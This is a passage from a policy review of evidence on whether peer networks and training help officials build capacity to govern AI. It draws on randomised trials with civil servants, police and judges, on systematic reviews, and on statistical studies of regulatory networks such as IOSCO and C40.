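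In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) distinguishes networks that exchange information from those set up to harmonise national rules, and argues that both make national laws more alike. An information network that surveys many countries and publishes a careful code of good practice gains authority even if the code is voluntary. Slaughter also reports an argument by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala that this convergence can make formal agreements easier to reach. For example, two regulators that already classify hospital AI incidents in the same way would have less to negotiate when their governments drafted an agreement to share reports.

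Slaughter recommends government networks to developing countries that need to strengthen their capacity to govern at home. However, a country's rules can converge with those of other countries without its capacity growing. For example, a government can copy a foreign rule word for word without having anybody to enforce it.

### Shared error, exclusion and weak accountability

People who trust one another can come to share the same mistake. Haas accepts that even well-meant common understandings can have serious unforeseen consequences, and cites Stephen Van Evera's work on the belief in offensive warfare before the First World War. Burt describes a process that could have the same result on a smaller scale, in which people may copy those around them when information is too ambiguous to judge for themselves. AI rules that few governments have tested are hard to judge in this way. Nine ministries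 might adopt a tenth's procedure because of its good reputation, and a newcomer might then mistake the ten identical procedures for ten independent judgements.

Keeping officials apart might not prevent this, since ministries that never meet may still read the same reports and hire the same consultants. A better safeguard is to have members write down their own view of a case before they hear anyone else's. Outside experts and members with contacts in other fields can also challenge what the group takes for granted, but outsiders won't do so if the convenor picks only those who already agree with the group.

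A second objection, which Slaughter reports, is that moving authority to networks of specialists favours countries that have specialists, which are mostly the richest. She replies that other international bodies are unequal too, citing the permanent seats on the UN Security Council and weighted voting at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. These examples show that the alternatives have the same fault, but that does not help a ministry that has no AI specialist to send.

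Citizens' groups can also be outsiders. Public Citizen, an American campaigning organisation, complained that industry dominated most of the working groups that harmonise product standards, and that these groups usually met in private. One proposed remedy is to bring campaigners and companies into the discussions. The political scientist Martin Shapiro objects that this gives more influence to "experts and enthusiasts", who do not represent the public any better. He would rather have identifiable government officials make the final decisions. The funding of the meetings is a related source of dispute.

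The charge of weak accountability is harder to answer because the confidentiality that critics object to also makes candour possible. According to Slaughter, the legal scholar Sol Picciotto traces the doubtful legitimacy of direct contacts between officials to their informality and secrecy, which also attract participants. Critics most often cite the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agreed on how much capital banks must hold. Some experts blamed its requirements for contributing to a global recession, and the legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued that the regulators were protecting their own autonomy.

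Slaughter answers that many countries keep their central bankers out of politics at home, so it is not obvious why they should face more political control when they coordinate abroad. She also notes that the Committee later tried and failed to agree on similar rules, as did securities regulators, which suggests that these networks are not all-powerful. She concedes that the worry would be more justified if networks began to make rules that their members could enforce directly.

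Publishing more documents helps only up to a point. Slaughter quotes the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who asks how people would know which documents to request if they don't know what is going on. Openness can also make it easier for lobbyists to press their case. In the game, officials could have more to lose by being candid as openness increases, until they go back to polished presentations.

A more workable answer is to let officials discuss, for example, a failed hospital system in confidence, but require any resulting rule to go through the normal public procedure at home. Public Citizen proposed something close to this for harmonisation talks, asking that American regulators keep a public record and invite comments as they would for a domestic rule. That would protect the public's say over the rule, but it would do less about the assumptions that officials pick up from one another and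 bring home. Slaughter expects critics who worry about those assumptions to demand more openness even from networks that only exchange information.

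## Randomised trials and systematic reviews

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which officials or offices take part in a programme, so the keen and well-staffed ones are equally likely to end up in either group. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the selection effect cannot be the reason.

Researchers have run randomised trials with civil servants, traffic police, mayors, judges and company managers. None of the trials described here gave officials from different governments a lasting network of peers, so each tests only some of the steps between contact and institutional change. Most examine what individuals learn and whether they apply it at work.

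### Training individuals or whole units

Civil servants in Ghana's ministries attend a two-week course every three to five years to qualify for a promotion interview. In *Can training improve organisational culture?*, Azulai, Rasul and colleagues randomly added a new module to this course and followed mid-level officials. Organisational culture and performance had both improved between 6 and 18 months after the training.

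Rasul, Rogger and Williams tested two versions of the training. In their trial plan, *Training for Productivity* (2017), they expected about 700 officials to take the course that year, half of whom would get the new module. Over three two-hour sessions, officials looked for problems in their own division, wrote a work plan for solving them, and acted out how their colleagues might react. The researchers also planned to choose about 100 course participants at random and invite their whole divisions, which had 11 members on average, to a one-day session on the same themes, where the members would agree on a charter of reforms.

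The whole improvement came from training individuals. The team sessions changed neither culture nor performance, although the plan was based on the expectation that a division would be more likely to change if everybody had been trained together. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea of adoption thresholds, which implies that an official who returns alone from training should find it hardest to get a new practice started.

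Several things could explain the difference, because the two versions differed in more than who attended. The individual module was part of a course that counted towards promotion, and participants took it outside the office. The team session was a separate day at civil service headquarters, and the head of the civil service had summoned the division by letter. Junior staff may have said little with their superiors in the room. Or one day may have been enough to write a charter but not to decide who would carry it out.

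A new trial in Ghana, described in *Strengthening State Capacity Through Evidence-Based Performance Diagnostics* (Augsburg, 2025), should help show how rank affects group discussion. It covers 170 directorates in 23 ministries and is due to run until September 2027. Some directorates get extra management training and then review their own performance in a discussion chaired by either a manager or a more junior member of staff. Observers record who speaks longest and how deeply the group discusses each topic.

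The first Ghanaian trial is encouraging for a convenor because a few hours of training for individuals improved the places where they worked. But those officials all worked for one government and spent the sessions planning a change in their own division. An AI official who spends the same six hours hearing about another country's strategy receives a different kind of training. The trial was also effectively smaller than its 700 participants suggest, because it was planned with only about 20 course sessions. People in the same session share a trainer and a group mood, so their results are not fully independent tests of the module.

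### How long the effects last

*Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of training for traffic police in and around Accra, Ghana's capital, where drivers often have to pay officers small bribes. The researchers randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts for the training, and about half the traffic officers in those districts, depending on the duty roster, attended two days of it, a week apart, in April and May 2019. The officers talked about why they had joined the police, practised difficult encounters and worked on a shared identity as "Agents of Change". Afterwards they joined WhatsApp groups, and in December 2019 they received a certificate and a lapel pin at a police ceremony.

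Twenty months after the training, the researchers reached 412 officers by phone. Those in the chosen districts had better attitudes towards citizens and stronger professional values. To measure honesty, they asked each officer to flip a coin four times in private and paid 10 cedis for every tail reported. Nobody could check an individual's answer, but four flips of a fair coin give two tails on average, so a group with a much higher average must include some liars. An officer could win up to 40 cedis, which was more than three hours' pay. The training significantly reduced cheating in this game. It had no robust effect on whether officers reported misconduct by colleagues or monitored their subordinates.

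The officers' better attitudes lasted at least 20 months, but the changes in their work on the roads faded sooner. In the 17 districts with usable records, officers filed more cases and sent more of them to court, and convictions and fines rose. The increase was concentrated in the first three months, and the officers mostly went back to their old way of working.

Harris and colleagues suggest three reasons. The training may have needed reinforcement, since the WhatsApp groups were busiest in those same three months and enforcement rose again somewhat after the ceremony. Superiors may have pushed back, since lower-ranked officers in the chosen districts were less likely to be promoted than those elsewhere. Or drivers may have started to obey the law, leaving less to enforce. The first explanation supports repeated engagement, but the timing is weak evidence for it, because officers' initial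 enthusiasm could have led them both to send more messages and to issue more fines.

The trial also found no sign that trained officers influenced untrained ones in the same district, which matters for programmes that rely on participants to brief their colleagues. An evaluator who surveyed only the participants, and only about their attitudes, would have reported success at 20 months and missed both problems.

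Traffic police work alone, with wide discretion and a strong temptation to take money. AI officials mostly don't work in these conditions, so the size of the effects on police is weak evidence of how much a course would affect AI officials. The gap between what people believe after a course and what they do at work probably generalises better, because an official who wants to report AI incidents candidly may have a superior who would rather they didn't.

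### Giving policymakers evidence and teaching them to use it

Sometimes a short briefing is enough to change policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They told randomly selected mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters. This measure is unusually good because it records what municipalities did, rather than relying on mayors' opinions of the briefing.

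However, the letters were an easy case because they were cheap, the research was clear, and a mayor could order them without a new law. Where AI policy has an equivalent, such as a tested form for reporting incidents, a convenor could circulate it without bringing people together in person. A briefing would help much less when a ministry has to decide whether to shut down a hospital's ranking system.

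Officials may also need to learn how to judge evidence before it affects their decisions. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tested a way to teach this to Pakistan's deputy ministers, who despite their job title were new entrants to the senior civil service. Each year about 15,000 people take the entrance exam and about 200 win a place. A lottery gave each deputy minister either a textbook on distinguishing cause from correlation or a self-help book. Each group then watched lectures by its book's author, wrote two essays and discussed the material online. The workshop counted for 5% of their graduation requirements.

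Four to six months later, officials who had studied the textbook scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in their regular examinations in research methods and public policy. That would put a typical trained official ahead of roughly 70 to 80% of the comparison group. They were also willing to spend four times as much public money on randomised trials and half as much on studies that show only correlation.

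The researchers then offered officials a choice between treating schoolchildren for worms and building computer labs, a decision the government faced at the time. After trained officials read a summary of a randomised trial on deworming, the share choosing it rose from 40% to 80%. The change came only from those who had underestimated the effect of deworming. Untrained officials did not respond to the summary in this way, and some moved further from the evidence.

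These effects are large, but there are reasons to discount them. Several of the measures, such as how highly officials valued randomised trials, were close to what the textbook teaches. Researchers can guard against selecting favourable results by publishing their plan beforehand, but Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered this trial in December 2022, more than a year after the training ended. Both groups also had essays, discussions and recognition from colleagues, so the trial measures the effect of the textbook's content and cannot show whether discussing it with peers helped.

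*Altruism in governance*, by the same team (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen), reports that training Pakistan's junior ministers in the usefulness of empathy increased their altruism, a trait closer to trust, by at least 0.4 standard deviations. The trained ministers volunteered more and scored better in teamwork assessments. They may not be more willing to admit a failure to a foreign colleague, since officials in that situation have something to lose.

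Shorter courses can still teach people something. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026) reports a trial of online training for 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The politicians chose a date without knowing the subject, and a lottery assigned them to a two-hour course on either using evidence or organising citizens' assemblies. The evidence course improved their statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence. But political constraints still affected how they used it, as when a council member understands a study but votes against its recommendation because voters would oppose it. The researchers registered this trial, too, after it had ended.

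### Trials with officials and AI

There are trials involving officials and AI, but those described here don't test peer learning. In 2021, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer registered a two-day experiment with 300 Pakistani deputy ministers (*Training Policymakers in AI*). One group would hear about the benefits of AI for policymaking, another about its dangers, and a third would get no training.

*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports a similar trial, which randomly assigned elite Pakistani bureaucrats to workshops on AI. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and changed their policy decisions, including increasing the money they allocated to digitisation. Citizens using an online platform also rated the trained officials' efforts more highly, particularly in land disputes. The researchers gave some officials additional training in what they call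 AI fairness activism, which reduced the officials' willingness to adopt AI, the funding they allocated and their ratings from citizens.

So a workshop on AI can change how an official spends public money, which is more than most evaluations of such workshops can show. But more spending on digitisation is not the same as governance capacity, and an official who becomes warier of an unfair system may be governing it better. The outcome measures don't show which group learned the right lesson. They do suggest that whoever writes the syllabus has some influence over policy, so convenors have reason to choose that person carefully.

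*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial of AI use by officials, involving 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts. One group got an AI assistant built for those courts and training on how to use it. Another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the control group got only the course. Training on the assistant increased its use fourfold compared with the general course. The training also moved judges towards tasks such as improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions, where the assistant's mistakes were harder to catch.

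Courts resolved more cases where more judges had received both the tool and the specific training. At the middle level of exposure, they resolved an estimated 1,848 extra cases a year per district, or 6.3% more than the average. Appeals fell slightly, so the judges do not seem to have made worse decisions in order to work faster. This finding concerns productivity and is not evidence that judges became better at ruling on AI. Practical training on the task at hand did more than a general introduction to the subject, and this lesson for training design probably applies more widely.

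Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of peer networks or repeated meetings among officials who govern AI. The evidence on repeated contact comes from companies.

### Repeated meetings in companies

Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, tested an arrangement much like a peer network. They randomly assigned 2,820 young Chinese firms to small groups whose managers met monthly for a year or to a control group without meetings. The meetings raised firms' revenue by 8.1%. Profits, borrowing, the number of business partners and a score for management practices also rose, and the effects were still present a year after the meetings ended. Firms randomly assigned to groups with better peers grew more.

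The researchers also looked for the reasons by giving some managers useful business information and checking whether others in the group learned of it. Managers did pass it on, particularly to people who were not their competitors. Managers also formed more business partnerships in their regular groups than in one-off meetings.

This is the best experimental support for repeated engagement, but it does not show that people learn more from regular meetings than from a single one. The comparison measured partnerships, and a manager has an obvious reason to get to know a supplier before signing a contract. Two regulators who want to share confidential incident reports may need to build similar trust, so part of the result could apply to agreements between governments. How much of the 8.1% came from learning and how much from new customers matters a great deal, because only the learning has a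 close equivalent in a health ministry.

Repeated contact can also bring people closer without leading them to exchange anything useful. *The Value of Bonding at Work* (Belot and Hakimov, 2025) reports a trial at a microfinance company in Kyrgyzstan with about 100 offices, averaging 12 employees each. Half the offices received money for six social events over three months. Staff picked from a list that included picnics, film nights and a singing competition. The researchers deliberately left out educational and work-related activities.

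Two weeks after the programme ended, staff in those offices scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on collegiality, a small effect. Part of this increase was automatic, since the score included how often people socialised. The reported number of close friends rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The offices also did better in a company-wide competition, although this advantage was only marginally significant three months later. Individual productivity did not measurably change.

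Belot and Hakimov found that the events had no significant effect on whether staff shared information or on whether they sought and gave advice. Staff did become more willing to do unpaid extra work for the company, which the researchers interpret as gratitude. A convenor's dinners and excursions may likewise make participants like each other better and feel grateful to whoever paid, without teaching them anything about AI incidents. However, the staff in the study already worked in the same office and could ask each other for advice any day, while officials from ten countries may not ask each other at all until they have met over dinner.

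The trial also measured turnover. About 10% of loan officers would normally have left by the end of the three months, and the events reduced this by an estimated 4 percentage points, with considerable uncertainty. Six months after the programme, the difference was no longer significant, so the events may have delayed departures more than they prevented them. Government officials often leave because of elections, rotation rules or better offers from industry, and a peer network can do little about these.

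Company managers and office staff differ from officials in other ways. The owner-manager of a small firm can try a peer's idea the next day and see from the accounts whether it worked. An official may need a director's signature, a lawyer's opinion and next year's budget, and may never find out whether the new procedure prevented any harm. The owner-manager also keeps the profit from a good idea, while an official is more likely to be blamed for a bad idea than rewarded for a good one. These differences make peers' ideas harder to use in government, so the Chinese results are more likely to overstate than to understate what similar meetings would do for a ministry. Managers were also more open with people they did not compete with, and governments that compete for AI investment may likewise share less with each other.

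### What two systematic reviews found

A systematic review searches for all the studies on a question and weighs them by quality, so a few striking trials are less likely to mislead readers. Two large reviews are related to this subject, but both are about what makes decision-makers use research evidence, which is only one part of governance capacity.

Langer, Tripney and Gough (2016), in *The Science of Using Science*, reviewed other reviews. They found 36, nearly all on health, and drew their conclusions from the 23 they rated sufficiently trustworthy and relevant. In a May 2025 preprint, *What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making*, Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues reviewed individual studies, considering only those on policymakers. They found 164, but only 18 compared what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

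| | Langer and colleagues | Nduku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with researchers | Unstructured contact tended not to increase the use of evidence. Brief contact with a clear purpose improved people's motivation or opportunity to use it | No impact evaluation tested contact by itself |
| Training in skills | Works if it improves both ability and motivation. One-off courses of half a day did not work | Three studies with positive results, none of them at low risk of bias |
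| Passive methods | Seminars and communities of practice without active teaching did not increase the use of evidence | Making evidence easier to obtain generally had small positive effects on people's capability to use it |
| Combining methods | Simpler programmes seemed more likely to succeed, though some intensive ones worked | Combinations may be necessary, but there were too few studies to test this |

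The reviews disagree most about training. Langer and colleagues call the evidence for it reliable, while Nduku and colleagues call it "very tentative". Both use the same framework to classify programmes, so differences in classification don't explain the disagreement. Langer and colleagues included many kinds of decision-makers, such as nurses and hospital managers, and graded the reviews they used. Nduku and colleagues accepted only studies of policymakers with a proper comparison, and graded each study. Their stricter standard is more relevant to AI officials. The three positive studies that met it covered public health teams in American states and localities, and the junior ministers in Pakistan. Nduku and colleagues add that the large effects in Pakistan may partly reflect measures too closely tied to the course.

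The reviews' findings on contact are easier to reconcile. The 2016 review found that it tended not to work, and the 2025 review found that nobody had tested it properly. These can both be true, since many of the studies behind the 2016 conclusion would not have qualified for the 2025 review. Langer and colleagues themselves call their evidence on unstructured contact cautious. They suspect that such programmes failed because nobody had worked out what the contact was for or how it should lead to better use of evidence.

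Results varied when contact was combined with other measures. Nduku and colleagues considered one American programme particularly promising. It taught researchers how policy is made, then linked them with policymakers. In Canada, researchers sent public health departments evidence chosen for their needs and gave some of them a knowledge broker, a person who helps staff find and apply research. The combination increased the use of evidence in departments that had paid little attention to research, but reduced it in departments that already valued research. If peer networks behave similarly, a ministry that already handles AI incidents well could gain nothing from a facilitator, or could even lose time working with one.

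Both reviews contain little evidence about what governments do. Only seven of the 18 evaluations that Nduku and colleagues found measured whether policymakers used evidence, usually by asking them, and none measured social or economic results. Six were at low risk of bias. The search ended in January 2023, so the review omits newer trials. Abate (2026) registered another trial, *Strengthening Evidence-Informed Policymaking*, which will test structured training in using research for policy decisions in Ethiopia.

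Research has found communities of practice ineffective at getting members to use research when members are left to pick up skills without active teaching. Convenors sometimes hear this as a broader claim that communities of practice are ineffective. A group of officials who work through one another's cases and try out a procedure between meetings is doing something different from the communities in that finding, while a mailing list with two webinars a year is much closer to them.

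The contact studied in these reviews was also between decision-makers and researchers, not among officials. Langer and colleagues looked separately at other social science and concluded that programmes should put more emphasis on bringing decision-makers together, because professionals who interact can develop shared standards of conduct. They offered this as an idea worth trying. Nine years later, Nduku and colleagues still found no evaluation that had tested even contact with researchers on its own.

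## Statistical studies of networks between governments

Governments join international networks by applying or being invited, not by random assignment, so researchers can only compare members with non-members. These studies cover more countries and longer periods than the trials do, and several of them examine what governments did as well as what officials thought. Their weakness is the selection effect, because governments that join may already have differed from non-members.

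### How a useless network can look effective

Suppose 100 health ministries can join a network on AI incidents. Fifty are strong, with good staff and a decent budget, and 50 are weak. Strong ministries can spare people for meetings, so 80% of them join, compared with 20% of the weak ones. Over the next few years, 60% of the strong ministries and 20% of the weak ones adopt a rule that hospitals must report AI faults. Joining the network has no effect on whether a ministry adopts the rule.

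| | Members | Members that adopt | Non-members | Non-members that adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ministries | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Weak ministries | 10 | 2 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All ministries | 50 | 26 (52%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

In the bottom row, 52% of members and 28% of non-members adopted the rule, but this difference of 24 percentage points disappears when strong ministries are compared with strong ones and weak with weak. An evaluator who looks only at the bottom row may credit the network with the difference.

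In practice, nobody can sort ministries by strength without error. Suppose the evaluator judges strength by budget and puts one ministry in five in the wrong group, with mistakes equally common among members and non-members. Members with large budgets will then appear to adopt the rule about 18 percentage points more often than non-members with large budgets, and the gap will be the same among ministries with small budgets. The correction removes only about a quarter of the false effect. Since scholars do not agree on how to measure capacity, any real study will have this problem to some degree.

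Selection also affects individuals. Officials whom governments send to international organisations tend to be more pro-European or cosmopolitan than their colleagues at home. Freyburg's *Transgovernmental Networks as an Apprenticeship in Democracy?* cites earlier research which found that they mostly held these views before they went, so the difference does not by itself show that working abroad changed them.

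### Similar governments and powerful ones

Many studies go beyond membership and examine whether governments come to resemble the ones they have ties with. A related problem is that similar governments are more likely both to form ties and to choose the same policies.

Two neighbouring countries may share a language and buy their hospital systems from the same company. Their officials are in regular contact because they can talk without an interpreter. When one of the company's updates goes wrong, both countries have the same accident, and both adopt a reporting rule within a few months. In the data, the rule appears to have spread from one ministry to the other, although each would have adopted it without the contact. Knowing which country acted first does not show that the other copied it, since the first country's parliament may just be faster.

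Even when a policy spreads through a network, peers may not be the reason. *Network relationships and standard adoption* describes two competing accounts. In one, regulators conform because they care about their reputation among their peers. In the other, weaker and newer jurisdictions follow standards that powerful ones have set. Researchers have found it hard to tell the two apart in practice. A convenor needs to know which is right, because if standards spread mainly from powerful jurisdictions to weaker ones, a network of ten small health ministries may change very little.

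### What counts as a result

The studies also measure different outcomes. In the hospital example, officials might come to believe that hospitals should report AI faults (a change in attitude), their country might pass a rule that requires reporting (formal adoption), or a regulator might investigate and fine a hospital that failed to report a fault (enforcement).

Only enforcement is close to governance capacity, because it takes trained staff, access to records and legal authority.

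### Moroccan officials and their attitudes

In the summer of 2008, Freyburg surveyed 150 officials in Moroccan ministries. Just over half had taken part in the European Union's Twinning programme, in which experts from European administrations work inside a partner country's ministry for up to two years. The officials rated 11 statements about good administration on a five-point scale. Eight described democratic practices, such as considering the views of affected citizens before deciding. The other three described the opposite, such as keeping all official information within the government.

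After allowing for age, education, rank and other differences, Twinning participants scored 1.69 points higher on the eight democratic statements, or about a fifth of a point per statement. Most officials already agreed strongly with these statements. The difference across all 11 statements was smaller, and a difference at least that large would occur about one time in seven even if the programme had no effect. Officials who had studied or worked in a democracy, or who regularly followed Western media, gave no more democratic answers than their colleagues. Freyburg concludes that contact has to be structured, personal and practical to change attitudes.

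The design partly addresses the selection problem. Twinning projects covered whole departments, so enthusiastic officials could not sign up individually, and the comparison group came from departments that did similar work. But the departments with projects may already have been more open to reform, and a single survey cannot show what their officials thought before the projects.

The weak result on undemocratic statements is also open to interpretation. Freyburg suggests that some officials were caught between two ideas of proper conduct. Alternatively, the three statements may have measured different things, since officials' answers to them were only loosely related.

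Participants may also have learned which answers Europeans like to hear. Freyburg counts this as a form of learning, which is reasonable for a study of how norms spread, but it is not evidence of how these officials behave at work. One European project leader said that the Moroccan participants regretted being unable to work the same way outside the programme. If so, they had learned something they could not use in their home institutions.

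### Securities regulators and adoption on paper

From 2001, the agencies that supervise Europe's stock markets met in the Committee of European Securities Regulators, which wrote voluntary standards for its members. In *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) examined whether agencies at the centre of this network adopted its standards sooner. They counted the years each pair of 29 agencies had sat together in the Committee, on its board and in its permanent and working groups. They then looked at how far each country had turned a 2003 standard on overseeing companies' financial reporting into binding national rules.

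By 2006, countries whose regulators were more central in the network had adopted more of the standard. By 2010, most of the others had caught up, so centrality was associated more with faster adoption than with greater eventual adoption. Some of this catching up was inevitable, because a country that had adopted the whole standard by 2006 had nothing left to adopt.

The main doubt is whether centrality itself influenced adoption. Regulators from older EU member states had more ties, and so did those from newer members with large financial industries. These two characteristics together explain more than 80% of the differences in centrality, but the statistical model of adoption includes neither. The apparent effect of centrality could therefore come from advantages that some countries already had, as with membership in the example of the 100 ministries. A sample of 29 also makes it hard to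 separate several explanations.

The order of events is uncertain too. Maggetti and Gilardi counted ties over the years up to 2006 and measured adoption in 2006, so some agencies may have changed their rules first and then joined a working group because they had experience to offer.

There is some evidence that the network mattered. A Committee executive told the researchers that a working group representing every member agency had written the standard, and that the same agencies were responsible for adopting it at home. In the Committee's own survey, three-quarters of the regulators rated its influence on national rules as quite high or very high. However, members have a reason to say that their meetings are useful, and the adoption scores came from the Committee's own review panel. Those scores also don't show whether anyone in the adopting countries then checked a company's accounts.

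### Insider trading and enforcement

Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, collected data on bans on insider trading in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006. A director commits insider trading, for example, by selling shares just before bad news about the company becomes public. Bach and Newman looked separately at whether a country adopted such rules and whether it then enforced them.

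Countries whose regulators had direct ties to powerful regulators abroad were more likely to adopt the rules. Countries that belonged to the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a forum for spreading good practice among regulators, were more likely to enforce them.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring capacity, because to bring a case a regulator needs people who can spot suspicious trades, the power to demand records, and lawyers who can argue in court. The pattern is also encouraging for peer learning, because it fits the idea that pressure from a powerful country can get a rule adopted while contact among practitioners helps regulators apply it.

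But a government that seriously intends to police its markets has good reason both to join IOSCO and to prosecute insiders. To rule this out, researchers would need to know why countries join. Bach and Newman (2014) studied that question in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation* and noted that very little was known about it. Membership might also help without any learning, for example if members can more easily get evidence from one another about trades placed abroad.

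*The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* argues instead that competition for investment, combined with countries' electoral laws, best explains both the adoption and the enforcement of insider trading laws. A government might join the forum and prosecute a few insiders to attract foreign investors, in which case the forum itself may have contributed little.

### Cities that joined a climate network

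A network could also increase capacity without improving the results that people care about. C40, a network of large cities that began in 2005, is a good place to look for such results because it selects its members, requires each to have a climate plan and helps them write it. *Do Transnational Municipal Networks Accelerate the Net-Zero Transition?* (Lot, Goyal and Hoppe, 2025) compared carbon dioxide emissions from 2002 to 2018 in 795 cities in OECD countries, including 43 C40 members. It used independent estimates of fossil-fuel emissions because earlier research suggested that C40 cities may under-report their emissions.

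Member cities emitted almost a fifth less per person than other cities. They were also much larger and richer, so the researchers compared how each group's emissions changed over time. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of joining, either immediately or up to three years later.

C40 may still have reduced emissions. One estimate, for the first five years of membership, is compatible with anything from a cut of 1.19 million tonnes a year to an increase of 0.86 million. The average member emitted about 33 million tonnes, so the study could have missed a reduction of 3 or 4%, but a large average effect looks unlikely.

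The comparison also assumes that members' and non-members' emissions would have followed parallel paths if nobody had joined. This assumption failed one of its two tests, because members' emissions had dropped in the year before they joined. Cities may have cut emissions to qualify, in which case the comparison missed an effect of the network, or C40 may have attracted cities that were already cutting. Lot and colleagues cannot say which, but the drop appears among the cities that joined in 2005. C40 did not exist in 2004, so those cities could hardly have been cutting emissions that year to qualify.

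Interviews and documents from two member cities help explain why joining C40 might not reduce emissions. Copenhagen had money, staff and a climate policy before it joined. Bogotá had less of each, and C40 gave it technical help and dedicated staff. Membership helped both cities raise or maintain their ambition. But Bogotá had not yet carried out any of its plans, because of funding gaps, poor coordination with other levels of government and political turnover. Copenhagen needed changes in national policy that it could not make.

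Deneault, Chan and O’Garra (2025), in *Scaling city climate action requires closing north south research divides*, reviewed studies from around the world and found that network membership was the factor most consistently associated with climate action by cities. This finding looks more positive than the C40 result but is compatible with it, because a city can act by adopting targets and plans long before its emissions fall, or without them ever falling. The association also reflects whatever led active cities to join networks.

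Most of these comparisons only distinguish members from non-members, which may hide an effect on the cities that participate most. *Overcoming gridlock?* reports that often only a small group of members is active, because network staff lack the time to work closely with every city. An evaluator of an AI network should therefore record who attended meetings and who did joint work, as well as who is a member.

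### How far the results apply to AI

None of these studies covered AI. Maggetti and Gilardi chose their network because it was especially likely to succeed, and they regard their results as an upper limit for European regulatory networks. Its members were similar agencies, independent of the electoral cycle, whose interests did not conflict at the start. AI officials differ more in their powers, and their governments want different things. A government that hosts a large AI company may want to protect it from reporting duties that neighbouring governments want to impose. An AI network with the same structure would probably have less influence on its members' rules.

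*Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* explains that national authorities supervised banks and markets themselves and created informal networks to exchange ideas where no treaty existed. Contact with colleagues could help a securities regulator use the powers it already had. Many AI officials are still waiting for comparable powers, so the link between IOSCO membership and enforcement may not hold for them until their parliaments grant those powers.

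Adoption is also a poorer measure of success for AI. The Committee's review panel could score countries against a standard that all the members had agreed on. AI has no such standard, and most frameworks remain untested. If an AI network leads its central members to adopt a rule two years sooner, the rule may turn out to be a mistake, which slower countries could avoid by watching them.

The finding about powerful regulators may apply more easily to AI. Insider-trading rules had strong international backing, so ties to powerful regulators pushed countries in roughly the same direction. But the largest powers disagree about how to regulate AI. If ties have the same effect in AI regulation, a small country's rules could depend on whether its officials know people in Brussels, Washington or Beijing, and networks could make countries' rules diverge as well as converge.

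## Surveys and evaluations of peer-learning programmes outside AI

Evaluators have surveyed and interviewed officials who took part in peer-learning programmes on budgeting, health, research use and diplomacy. Their reports describe what happens after a meeting in more detail than the statistical studies, which can show that network members adopted a rule sooner than non-members but not what happened in their offices in between. However, the answers depend on officials' memories and on how frank they are about a programme that may have paid for their travel.

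### What organisers want and what learners say they gained

In 2015, Andrews and Manning studied both the organisers of peer-learning programmes and the learners. To study organisers, they collected 52 programmes, starting with well-known ones and adding those that interviewees mentioned, and relied mostly on what the organisers had published online. To study learners, they circulated a questionnaire through professional organisations and an executive course, and 84 people replied. They warn that the respondents are not a representative sample, and they could not calculate a response rate. Over 90% of respondents had taken part in peer learning, so the survey provides almost no evidence about officials who turned down an invitation.

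Organisers usually described their goals as results for a whole country, such as less corruption, so Andrews and Manning had to infer from programme descriptions what participants were supposed to learn. About 95% of programmes aimed to share formal knowledge, for example through written case studies. About 75% aimed to have officials share experience that nobody had written down, about 70% to have them support and encourage one another, and only about 35% to have them work together on something.

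Learners mostly reported learning from other people's experience, including how to build a team, how to keep political support and which reform to attempt first. Formal knowledge came second. Andrews and Manning consider this a fairly good match with what organisers wanted, but organisers ranked their priorities differently, and their activities reflected that ranking. More than 60% of organisers used reports by outside experts, while little more than a third arranged visits to see how a colleague's office worked.

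Three-quarters of the learners said that their most memorable experience of peer learning had lasted at least a few weeks, and 45% said a year or more. This fits the case for repeated engagement, but asking about the most memorable experience favours long programmes, which offer more to remember. Learners were not asked about long programmes that taught them nothing.

Most programmes kept people in contact but did less to help them turn what they heard into something they could use at home. Only about 10% of organisers had participants discuss as a group what they had learned. One exception was a World Health Organization programme for health districts. Staff from different clinics compared their results, visited the clinics that did best, and worked out together why those clinics did well and how others could copy them.

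Andrews and Manning found evaluation documents for 34 of the programmes. Besides counting events and attendance, about 60% reported overall results, such as progress with a reform, but few examined what participants had learned. Without that information, an organiser who knows that 200 officials attended a conference and that a budget law changed two years later can't tell whether the two are connected. Andrews and Manning suggest that organisers may care more about bringing people together than about what they learn, or may not know how to measure learning.

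### A programme that followed officials home

Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE) put much more effort into finding out what officials did afterwards. The UK's former Department for International Development (DFID) funded it with £15.7 million from 2013 to 2017. Its six projects in 12 African and Asian countries tried to get officials to use research when making policy. *Final Evaluation of the Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE) Programme* (Vogel and Punton, 2018) covers six of these countries. The evaluation team consulted 567 people over three years, including participants, their colleagues and managers, and outsiders.

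BCURE consisted mostly of courses, coaching and help with drafting policies, along with a few peer exchanges, such as one between parliamentary staff in Zimbabwe and their counterparts in Ghana and Uganda. The evaluation did not cover the international networks that some projects supported. It is useful here because it examines what happens when officials try to apply a lesson in a ministry. At that stage it probably matters less whether the lesson came from a trainer or a foreign colleague.

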